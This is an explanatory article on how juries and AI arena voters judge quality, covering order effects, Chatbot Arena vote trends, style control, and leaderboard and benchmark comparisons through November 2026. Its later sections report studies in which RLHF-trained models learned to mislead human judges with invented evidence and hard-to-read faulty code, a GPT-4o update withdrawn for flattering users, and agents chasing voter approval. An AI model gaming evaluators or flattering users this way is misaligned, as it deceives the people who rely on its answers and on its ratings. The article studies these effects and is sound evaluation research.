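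Bodington's review cites work by Wändi Bruine de Bruin that also found order effects in singing and figure-skating competitions, whether juries scored after each performance or waited until the end. In all these contests, the results depended partly on performance order, which should be irrelevant. Order explains only some of the ranking, so musical ability still counted, but order can decide who wins among finalists of similar ability.

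### Silent videos of pianists

In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay showed participants six-second clips of the top three finalists from international competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Professional musicians were right about 47% of the time with silent video, about 21% with sound alone and about 30% with both. Novices showed a similar pattern. Most participants had expected sound to matter most.

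The experiment counted the original jury's decision as the correct answer, and that jury had watched the performers as well as listened to them. If stage manner influenced the jury, silent video would predict its choice even if the best musician lost. But stage manner may also reflect musical skill, and six seconds is very little sound on which to separate three outstanding players, whereas a gesture is visible at once. The results therefore don't establish that juries judge music by looks.

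In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (2018), Samuel Mehr, Daniel Scannell and Ellen Winner reproduced the effect with Tsay's materials but did not find it consistently with other sets of performances. Tsay's participants shifted to a visual cue when the audible differences were too small to use. It remains unclear whether listeners do this in general, or when they hear a whole concerto.

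### Abstract paintings and a child's work

In *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner (2011) tested the common claim that a child could have painted abstract art. They paired paintings by abstract expressionists with similar-looking ones by children, chimpanzees, monkeys and elephants, then asked art students and psychology students which painting in each pair they liked more and which was better. Some pairs had no labels, and others had labels such as "artist" and "child" that were either correct or reversed.

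Both groups chose the professional's work more often than chance would explain, roughly 60 to 70% of the time, even when the labels were reversed. On the Elo scale, that is a lead of about 70 to 150 points. Art students liked the professional works more often than the other group did, but the two groups did not differ in which works they judged better. Students who chose a professional's painting were more likely to explain their choice by the artist's intentions.

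The students' preferences still tracked quality despite misleading labels, even though the students could not have painted the works themselves. But the gap between established artists and animals or young children is wide, so the result doesn't show that the students could have ranked the artists against one another. A painter's professional status is also an imperfect measure of quality, though a better one than the label.

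### AI writing and pictures

Blind comparisons of human work with that of AI systems, which keep improving, raise the same questions. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) compared poems by ten well-known poets with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model at the time. Non-expert readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

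Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers took the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. If so, readers shifted to judging the poems by ease of reading, which runs against what many critics value in poetry. But preferring a clear poem to an obscure one is not a mistake in the way that accepting a wrong calculation is.

Experts can judge writing differently from lay readers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon asked both AI models and writers from graduate creative-writing programmes to imitate award-winning authors. Other readers then compared the passages blind. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, while lay readers showed no such clear preference.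 A pool of mostly lay readers would have missed a difference that was plain to the experts.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model by training it further on each author's complete works. This time the experts preferred the AI passages, both for quality and for closeness to the author's style. Their earlier verdict had therefore been a response to features of the text that further training could change, rather than a fixed objection to machine writing. The votes don't show whether the fine-tuned passages were better writing or only lacked the habits that had put experts off.

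Viewers do a little better than chance at telling AI pictures from human ones. The writer Scott Alexander (2024) reported in *How Did You Do on the AI Art Turing Test?* that about 11,000 people tried to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. The median score was 60%, and the two best-liked pictures were both made by AI. Alexander had left out pictures with obvious signs of AI, so the score is weak evidence of how well people spot typical AI images. The score also doesn't measure quality, because people can prefer a picture whether or not they can tell who or what made it.

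### Disagreement without error

A judge who gives the same wine a Bronze and a Gold in one flight has made at least one mistake by their own standard, but two judges who disagree may both be reporting their taste accurately. *Wine experts' rating* examines five famous critics' ratings of 62 fine Bordeaux wines from 2003 to 2011. Some critics consistently favoured wines from particular areas, even after the analysis allowed for the weather and each wine's official ranking. More tastings would measure those preferences more precisely but would not make the critics agree.

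Judges may score the same wine by different criteria. Bodington reports from discussions after a tasting that one judge had prioritized how typical a wine was of its kind, another its quality and another personal enjoyment. Some had also considered the wine's likely price. Averaging their scores combines these criteria with weights that nobody chose.

Differences in taste limit what juries can show about rankings of AI models. When readers compare poems or birthday toasts, their preference may be all that matters, and a split vote can accurately reflect their different tastes. But an answer about a drug dose or a legal deadline can be wrong however many readers prefer it. Wine juries are a good guide to how noise and cues affect votes on such factual questions, but their disagreements overstate the error wherever judges were asked partly for their own taste.

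## How well arena voters and experts still tell models apart

Many models on the arena site never change, so votes on the same two models can be compared over time. If the verdicts shift, the cause must lie in the voters, their prompts or the site.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) ran this test on votes that Chatbot Arena collected from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models with fixed versions. These were either dated releases that developers offer as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or open-weight models, whose parameters are public. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

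### Harsher verdicts on the same models

Voters chose "both are bad" in 17.1% of these battles. Within the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the fourteen pairs with at least fifty battles in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

Chen and colleagues suppose that each voter has a threshold of acceptable quality and rejects both answers when even the better one falls below it. Rejections can therefore rise because thresholds go up, voters look more closely and find more flaws, or the answers get worse for some outside reason, such as harder prompts.

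Harder prompts explain little of the rise. It was still 1.63 points a month after the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and 1.30 points among easy English prompts with a single reply. Changes to the voting page don't explain it either, because rejections also rose between one update and the next. The rise was still 1.16 points a month for pairs of models whose answers kept a stable length, which makes it less likely that companies caused it by changing how they ran supposedly fixed models, for instance by capping the length of answers.

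Individual voters also became harsher. The log identifies voters only by a code based on their network address, which can cover several people. Among the 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month, rejections of both answers from the same pair of models rose by 1.90 points a month. Later newcomers were also more likely to reject both answers in their first vote. Meeting a strong model in one battle did not make voters harsher in the next, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience of AI in general.

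The models on the site improved greatly over the same period. By their ratings, an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all battles at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### Did voters get worse at choosing?

A voter with higher standards may still be good at picking the better answer. If voters were getting worse at telling models apart, that would instead show up in the decisive votes. When two models are 119 Elo points apart, the stronger one wins 66.5% of decisive votes if the discrimination parameter γ is 1, 58.5% if γ is 0.5, and 50% if γ is 0, where voters are guessing.

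Chen and colleagues looked for a drift in how often voters preferred the stronger of two models at least 20 points apart. In 2024 the stronger model won an average of 66.5% of decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 percentage points a month. The 95% interval for the total change between January and mid-August ran from −1.9 to +1.9 percentage points. If every pair had the same gap, a fall of 1.9 percentage points would mean voters had lost about 12% of their ability to tell models apart. Real gaps vary, so the loss could be somewhat larger, but a loss of half would have been obvious.

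The stronger model's share fell during the first months of the data, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. This would happen if voters were getting worse at telling models apart, but the drop is weak evidence because only 8% of the votes date from 2023 and the early ones cover a small set of models.

The stronger model's flat share of decisive votes in 2024 could also hide a change in how well voters told models apart, because the kind of votes that counted as decisive changed. Nearly all the extra rejections replaced decisive votes, while ties stayed constant. If decisive votes fell from 70 to 56 in every 100, and the 14 lost votes had been guesses split evenly between the two models, removing them should have raised the stronger model's share from 66.5% to about 71%. If the share stayed flat,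 the remaining voters must have lost about a fifth of their ability to tell the models apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold model alone doesn't predict a stable share, which also depends on which comparisons drop out.

If voters' standards rise and they reject both answers more often, the rating gaps between models can shrink even though neither the models nor voters' ability to compare them has changed. Chen and colleagues count a rejection of both answers as half a win for each model when they calculate ratings, as Arena does with ties. If the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of decisive votes but decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, its lead shrinks from 82 points to 65.

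The study can't show how well people judge today's models. The first version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, was among the strongest models in the data, but by 22 November 2026 it ranked 236th of the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard. Voters may find it much harder to choose between two models that rarely make visible mistakes than between the models of 2024, which made many.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

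On 22 November the top ten models on the text leaderboard were within 26 points of each other, from Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 1,501. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first should win 53.7% of the votes against the tenth. Confirming that lead from their direct battles alone would take nearly 700 votes. Given the intervals in the second November snapshot, the tenth model could rank anywhere from fourth to 21st.

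The votes separate models more clearly further down the leaderboard. In that snapshot, the leader should win 62% of the votes against the 100th-place model and 80% against the 300th. The leaderboard still includes models that were once at or near the top, so their current scores show how far the frontier has moved on a single scale.

| Model | At or near the top in | Score in November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon's expected share of votes |
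|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 1,288 ± 5 | 80% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | 1,346 ± 3 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 1,445 ± 2 | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | 1,486 ± 4 | 56% |

Arena votes still show progress, since each leading model scores well above the one before. The leading score rose by about 4 points a month from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, about 7 from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, and about 3.5 from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon. Because the first of these gains was nearly as slow as the last, one slow year doesn't establish that voters have reached a limit.

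The gap in scores among the top models has also narrowed over the past year. On 5 December 2025, the first-place model on Arena scored 1,491 and the ninth scored 1,448, a difference of 43 points. In November 2026 the difference was 25. This is partly because the list grew from 280 models to 427. Ninth place in the shorter list corresponds roughly to 14th in the longer one, and the 14th model in November 2026 was 33 points behind the leader. Six of the top ten entries that month were Anthropic models and three were from Google, including successive versions that one would expect to be similar.

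Scores at the top of the leaderboard have been close before. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,451 points, and Claude Opus 4.1, with 1,446, joint first. Two months later, newer models led both by a wide margin. The gap at the top appears to widen when one company makes a large advance and narrow again as others catch up.

Changes in the voting make comparisons over time less exact. Since 12 May 2026, Arena has counted votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. These battles tend to involve harder prompts, and Arena leaves out their ties. Leaving out ties normally widens the gaps between models, so this change is unlikely to have caused the narrowing.

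Voters today still seem willing to pick a winner in most battles. Comparing the November scores with and without ties shows that, for each of the top eight models, between 23% and 26% of votes had no winner. In the log from 2023 and 2024, ties and rejections together made up 36%. Part of that drop comes from the new battles, which contribute no ties. Voters may also be choosing by style, so a high share of decisive votes doesn't prove that they can tell which model is better.

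### Converging models, easy prompts or saturated raters

The top arena scores could be close together for three reasons. The leading models may have converged, in which case nobody should find large differences between them on any task. Users' prompts may be too easy to separate the models, in which case harder prompts should spread the scores even with the same voters. Or voters may be unable to see the differences, in which case specialists looking at the same two answers should see what the voters missed.

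Arena publishes a separate ranking for hard prompts. On 22 November, its top ten ranged from 1,547 points to 1,522, a spread of 25 points compared with 26 on the full leaderboard. The top model led Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, by 227 points on hard prompts and 222 on the full leaderboard. Hard prompts therefore barely changed the gaps, even between a frontier model and a clearly much weaker one.

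That result seems to be only weak evidence against easy prompts as the explanation, because the hard category contains nearly half of all votes (4.46 million of 9.24 million). Many of those prompts may be routine for a 2026 model. Answers to harder prompts may also be harder to judge, which would offset any wider gap in quality.

The order changed a little on hard prompts, where Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 14th, compared with eighth overall. Rankings on harder prompts can be more relevant but less precise. On hard prompts in English, Arena had only 1,022 votes for the leader and gave its score a margin of error of 19 points either way, so the leader could rank anywhere in the top 13.

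### Prompts from experts

A narrower filter produced much larger differences. In November 2025 Arena launched Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares it with the general ranking for 139 models that scored at least 1,300. The comparison uses data from 1 December 2025 and adjusts both rankings for style.

Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost level on general prompts, at 1,460 and 1,465 points. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1,545 and Grok scored 1,440. With that 105-point lead, Opus should win about 65% of the votes between them on expert prompts.

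Falling discrimination alone can't explain this pair, because a lower γ would shrink a 105-point lead towards zero but never reverse it. Either the two models have different strengths on general and expert prompts, or something other than quality, such as tone, helped Grok with general users or Opus with experts.

The example is also extreme. Arena chose it from the 9,591 possible pairs among 139 models because the contrast was striking. Most models' scores changed much less. Reasoning models typically scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while other models scored 9 points lower. That 24-point difference would shift a win rate by about 3 percentage points.

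The advantage of reasoning models fits the idea that experts reward capability, since careful reasoning should matter more on hard problems. But there are clear exceptions. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points on expert prompts without extended reasoning and only about 52 with it, and the early reasoning model o1-preview lost 11. Experts may have disliked something about the answers Opus 4.5 gave with extended reasoning, or the difference may be partly noise from a smaller set of votes.

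Arena Expert changes the prompts and the voters at the same time, so it can't show which of them mattered. Experts may see flaws that other people miss, or their questions may be the only ones hard enough to produce flaws. Separating the two would require ordinary voters and experts to judge the same answers to the same prompts.

### Professionals judging very short answers

Expert raters don't always distinguish clearly between models. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising and marketing professionals compared answers from 16 models to briefs for 100 brands. They saw two anonymous answers in random order and chose the one they preferred, unless the two seemed too similar or they weren't sure. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, to OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025.

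The models scored close together across the 11,012 comparisons. The best model, DeepSeek Chat, led the worst by 78 Elo points, which means it would win about 61% of votes between them. Within each of the three kinds of brief, the range rarely exceeded 52 points. The fit used only comparisons in which a participant picked a winner, so draws didn't narrow the gaps.

Arena voters find much larger differences among some of the same models. On the November 2026 leaderboard, GPT-4.5 Preview was at least 170 points ahead of the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that the benchmark used. The marketing professionals judged no two of the 16 models to be that far apart.

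A likely reason is that the task called for very short answers. One kind of brief asked for an insight in fewer than ten words, and the other two asked for a campaign idea in fewer than fifty. That leaves little room for the abilities that separate strong models from weak ones, such as following a long argument or writing code that runs. An older model can also produce a good slogan by luck. If this is right, the task is saturated, and a better judge would reach much the same result.

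Differences in taste would also narrow the gaps between scores, because opposing preferences can cancel out even when nobody is guessing. Participants in the United States favoured o3, while those in Australia and the United Kingdom tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat and ranked o3 lower. Participants had no written standard for creativity, so they could legitimately disagree about what made an idea good.

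Noise makes the order within this narrow range less reliable. Each model took part in about 1,400 comparisons, so its score has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The scores are precise enough to separate the top from the bottom, but not most models from their neighbours. Bhat and colleagues warn that rankings for subgroups may be unstable, and advise companies to choose a model based on factors such as cost and control over brand voice.

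Bhat and colleagues had language models judge the answers in three different setups. The resulting rankings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' ranking, and each judge had its own biases.

### Arena scores beside a benchmark index

Benchmark scores are another comparison, since they don't depend on what a voter notices. The research group Epoch AI merges many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores are also uncertain. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano scores 141 (interval 136 to 146), and the newer GPT-5.4 mini scores 149 (interval 146 to 155).

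The index and the arena agree over a wide range of ability. GPT-5 nano, for example, is far below the frontier on both, with about 1,338 points on the text leaderboard. But the two rank the top models differently. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Arena's list later that month, Fable 5.2 was eighth. GPT-6 Astra had been on the text leaderboard since September, but no OpenAI model ranked above 23rd in the second November snapshot. The highest-ranked OpenAI model scored 1,485 ± 4, and the leader should win 56% of the votes against it.

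This mismatch could arise because voters no longer notice the capabilities that benchmarks measure, or because everyday chat requires different abilities. A model that solves harder mathematics problems scores higher on the index, but someone asking for a recipe or a cover letter would see no benefit. Voters' preferences for tone could widen the mismatch further.

Changes over time could help separate these explanations. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Fable 5.2's record score was above that trend. Over the past year, by contrast, the leading arena score rose at about half its earlier pace. Capability gains may therefore be affecting votes less than they used to, which would be consistent with a soft ceiling.

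The comparison is weak evidence, however, because it depends on the scores of a few leading models and on the starting point, and Arena changed its mix of prompts and votes during the year. The two scales also have different units, so a point on the index may not always correspond to the same number of Elo points. A stronger test would be to calculate the correlation between the two scores separately for each generation of models. If voters were becoming less able to tell models apart, the correlation should weaken among newer models even when their benchmark scores are spread as widely as those of older ones.

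### Grading work that the graders know well

Epoch AI also compared models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), its staff graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index.

People who know a kind of work well can therefore find a substantial difference between two frontier models that score almost the same on benchmarks. That makes it less likely that the leading models have converged on everything that matters to users. Epoch describes models that reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These faults would be easy to miss in a quick vote, because a reader has to know the existing ideas to recognise that a proposal isn't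 new, and understand the results to notice that the most important one is missing.

The 17-point difference can't be converted into an Elo gap, because it measures how close the work came to a standard, not how often one model beat the other. It also doesn't show that the index was wrong, since two models can be equally good at problems with definite answers and still differ in open-ended research. The graders all came from one organisation, so they may share preferences about how research should look, and graders from a different institute might have found a smaller gap or none.

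None of the six models Epoch tested met its standard on any of the tasks drawn from its own work, so the staff who graded them could have done the work better themselves. Graders may not keep that advantage. The staff's success shows that experts can still tell today's best models apart on tasks that humans do better, but not whether they could rank two models that both outperformed them.

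## Length, formatting and tone in the votes

Length is the easiest feature of style to count. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, held blind votes between eleven assistants built on the same base model, and the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern on an arena that the data company runs inside its own chat application. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

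Neither result shows that length itself wins votes, because longer answers may be more complete and better models may write more. Arenas try to separate these explanations with style control, which adds measured style features to the Bradley-Terry fit.

### How style control works

Chatbot Arena's method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the site at the time. For each answer, the researchers counted the tokens, headers, lists and bold passages. They turned each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B)/(A + B). Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. Dividing each relative difference by its standard deviation across all battles puts the four features on a common scale. The fit then becomes

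P(A wins) = σ(s_A − s_B + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)

where the z terms are the standardised differences and each β is the weight of one feature. The fit estimates the weights and the models' scores together. It can tell them apart because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If models win more often in the battles where they write unusually much compared with their opponent, the fit attributes the extra wins to length. The remaining scores predict how the models would do against each other if their answers matched in length and formatting.

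In 2024 the weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weights rose to 0.111 for lists and 0.056 for bold text, so this fit attributed to formatting some of the effect that the full fit attributed to length.

A weight of 1 equals about 174 Elo points, so a length advantage of one standard deviation added 43 points. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3, and model A writes 650 tokens where model B writes 350. The relative difference is 300/1,000, or one standard deviation. If the answers are equally good, A wins 56% of the votes. If B's answers are 30 points better, A still scores 13 points higher.

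Style control substantially changed the ranks of some well-known models. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena has shown style-controlled scores by default since May 2025.

### Estimates from 2026

In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model. People then compared the ten assistants with each other and with NVIDIA's own assistant. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its assistant and had three more days to improve it. The table shows the style weights from both stages, with Elo equivalents in brackets.

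| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, stage 1 | RSI Arena, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 (43) | 0.169 (29) | 0.394 (68) |
| Lists | 0.031 (5) | 0.294 (51) | 0.222 (39) |
| Headers | 0.024 (4) | −0.007 (−1) | 0.117 (20) |
| Bold text | 0.019 (3) | 0.223 (39) | −0.007 (−1) |

The individual weights are imprecise because the stages had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes. In stage 1, the 95% interval for length ran from −0.04 to 0.37. The combined effect is steadier, with an answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features gaining about 118 points in stage 1 and 126 in stage 2. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so a small sample can show that the features together win votes without showing which ones do.

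Style control narrowed the stage 1 spread between the agents' assistants from 365 points to 208. NVIDIA's own assistant fell from 1,182 to 1,094, level with the one trained by GPT-6 Astra. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which wrote very short answers, gained 91 points but stayed last.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They measured formatting, length and vocabulary variety, which is the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window. When all the features were fitted together, an answer one standard deviation ahead in vocabulary variety had 16.8% better odds of winning, equivalent to about 27 Elo points. The same lead in bold text was equivalent to 18 points, and in length to 14. These values aren't comparable with Arena's, because Zilinskas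 and colleagues standardised the raw difference between two answers rather than the relative difference.

The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48. Compar:IA's live leaderboard uses a narrower correction for length and formatting. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

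### When style is part of the quality

A large change in rank under style control doesn't show that the new rank is more accurate. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question where an answer that explains each step is both longer and better. Suppose a model leads by 100 points because it covers more of each question, which also makes its answers one standard deviation longer. With Arena's 2024 weights, style control would take 43 points off its lead, even though the voters made no mistake.

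In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges graded answers against lists of criteria. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one family of models wrote 2.3 times as much as another, and their average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875. The judges rewarded answers that met more of the criteria, and for a given question those answers tended to be longer. Arena voters have no list of criteria, so they may also reward length for its own sake, but their votes would show the same association between length and winning either way.

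Scale AI found that its users favoured answers that took longer to load, possibly because they associated the wait with careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th. But extended thinking takes time and also improved answers to hard prompts, so the correction may have removed part of a real advantage.

Correcting for style has not so far brought arena rankings closer to benchmarks, as it should if style were mostly a distraction. For the 38 Compar:IA models with a score on Epoch AI's index, the rank correlation between arena and index was 0.72 before any correction, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after the full correction. Correcting for formatting also lowered the correlation with six other benchmarks. All these differences could be due to chance, and benchmarks miss much of what makes an answer useful.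 In the first stage of *RSI Arena*, the correlation between benchmark progress and votes was 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

Zilinskas and colleagues also found that models that used more formatting had higher ratings before correction, with a correlation of 0.60. Formatting may have raised those ratings, or stronger models may organise their answers better. In ordinary votes, raters judge a model's usual style and its skill together, so the researchers recommend publishing rankings from both before and after correction.

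Corrected scores can also poorly predict which answers people will choose, because people vote on the answers as written, including their differences in length and formatting. In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, the assistant trained by GPT-6 Astra was 7 points ahead of NVIDIA's with style control and 93 points behind without it. In a round of extra battles between leading assistants, some with web search, NVIDIA's won 39 against the Astra-trained assistant, lost 18, and had 8 ties or rejections. With those eight counted as half a win each, NVIDIA's assistant scored 66%, close to the 63% that the uncorrected scores imply.

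### Tone, confidence and flattery

Style control adjusts only for features that someone has measured, and tone is harder to measure than bold text. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a language model sorted answers into five levels of tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points, and beat negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

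These win rates don't isolate tone, since the models that write cheerfully may be better in other ways. Arena added tone and emoji to the style-controlled fit, and a positive tone still helped models win votes. The correction lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style.

Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that people notice fewer errors in answers that are worded confidently. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A rater who doesn't know the relevant fact can still see a grammatical mistake, but will read the factual error as just another statement.

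Other studies that Huang and colleagues cite found that people also favour flattering answers, as do models trained to predict people's preferences. A program could count compliments or phrases such as "certainly", but the counts would be hard to interpret. Confident wording is justified in a model that is usually right, so a correction for confidence would penalise that model along with those whose confidence is unjustified. Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and detecting that requires the correct answer.

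### Higher approval without better answers

Companies also train models on people's preferences, which reinforces whatever wins approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 people hired online had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

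The researchers trained one question-answering model with rewards from a model of Chatbot Arena votes, and another with rewards from a model of people's judgments on that particular task. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because they had seen their students rely on such tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
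|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, task judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the models were trained on task judgments, the judges did worse than a coin flip. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to read but still passed the students' tests. Style control would not catch this, because the models persuaded through their arguments, not through length or layout.

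The experiment used models with about 7 billion parameters and judges who were short of time, and each judge saw one output instead of a pair. With more time, the judges might have caught more errors, but many arena votes are probably quick too.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that one of several probable causes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that limited flattery. Small-scale trials had suggested that users liked the update, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A ranking based on those users' preferences would probably have placed the update above the version it replaced.

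More recent evidence is mixed. In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, eight of the ten agents brought their assistants closer to NVIDIA's in the style-controlled votes, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Benchmark results hardly changed, and the agents that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks. One assistant gained 68 points with voters while its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5 out of 100.

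Some agents noticed what voters rewarded. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and made its assistant write more. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median of 61 tokens per answer to 508 and gained 305 points relative to NVIDIA's, or 172 after style control. Its benchmark progress rose by only 4 points, on a scale where the base model scores 0 and NVIDIA's assistant scores 100. But a fifth of its earlier answers were shorter than 150 characters, so many users probably got more useful answers after the change.

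Assistants didn't need to write longer answers to gain points, however. The assistant trained by Step 5 Preview kept its answers about the same length and gained 98 points, and GPT-6 Astra's assistant wrote much shorter answers without losing points. Agents also used the feedback to fix repetition, unnecessary refusals and answers that broke off early. The agents had extra training time as well as the votes, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the feedback.

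### Does style matter more as capability gaps close?

Style can gain influence without any change in how people vote. Suppose style differences between answers have a standard deviation of 43 points, as length differences did in 2024, and are independent of quality differences. The table shows what happens as the quality differences shrink.

| Standard deviation of quality differences | Style's share of the variation | Battles in which the better answer keeps the advantage |
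|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 4% | 93% |
| 100 points | 16% | 87% |
| 50 points | 43% | 77% |
| 25 points | 75% | 67% |

This follows from the arithmetic, as long as style differences don't shrink too. A stronger claim is that voters rely on style more when they are unsure, which would make β itself larger for closely matched answers. If so, style would distort close rankings more than the table suggests, and keeping the order right would require a larger share of informed voters.

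No study here settles the stronger claim. A clean test would randomly vary the formatting in pairs of answers with known differences in quality, then check whether formatting sways more votes when the quality gap is small. The existing studies instead compare style's effect across groups of votes that also differ in other ways.

On Compar:IA, style did not matter more among the best models. Zilinskas and colleagues split the models into three tiers by rating and estimated the effects of style within each. An advantage of one standard deviation in bold text added about 32 Elo points in the bottom tier and 22 in the top tier. Lists helped in the bottom tier and slightly hurt in the top one, while headers helped about equally in both. These results are only weak evidence against the stronger claim, because formatting helped determine which tier a model was in, and models in the top tier aren't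 necessarily closer to each other than those at the bottom.

*RSI Arena* suggests the opposite. Between its two stages, the style-controlled spread among the agents' assistants fell from 208 points to 132. The weight on length more than doubled, though the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain that increase. The weights on lists and bold text fell, and the two stages used different questions.

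*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes to compare each pair of models' head-to-head results with those predicted from their results against shared opponents. Among unrelated models, votes on the closest fifth of pairs were slightly more decisive than predicted. This is indirect evidence that voters don't become much less sensitive to quality when two models are close, since that would have made those votes less decisive.

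Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores predicted, measured in log odds. The effect was stronger when the two models' answers were more alike in wording and formatting. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. If so, substance may count for more when answers differ little in style. But related models also tied more often, in 44% of votes compared with 35% for unrelated pairs, so voters either saw a clear difference or saw none.

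Conversation length offers some support for the stronger claim. On Compar:IA, using one standard deviation more bold text than the other model raised a model's odds of winning by 30% when people voted after a single exchange and by 7% when they voted after several. Voters may have relied less on formatting once they had seen more of each model's work. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully. The effect of answer length fell only slightly, and that drop could be due to chance.

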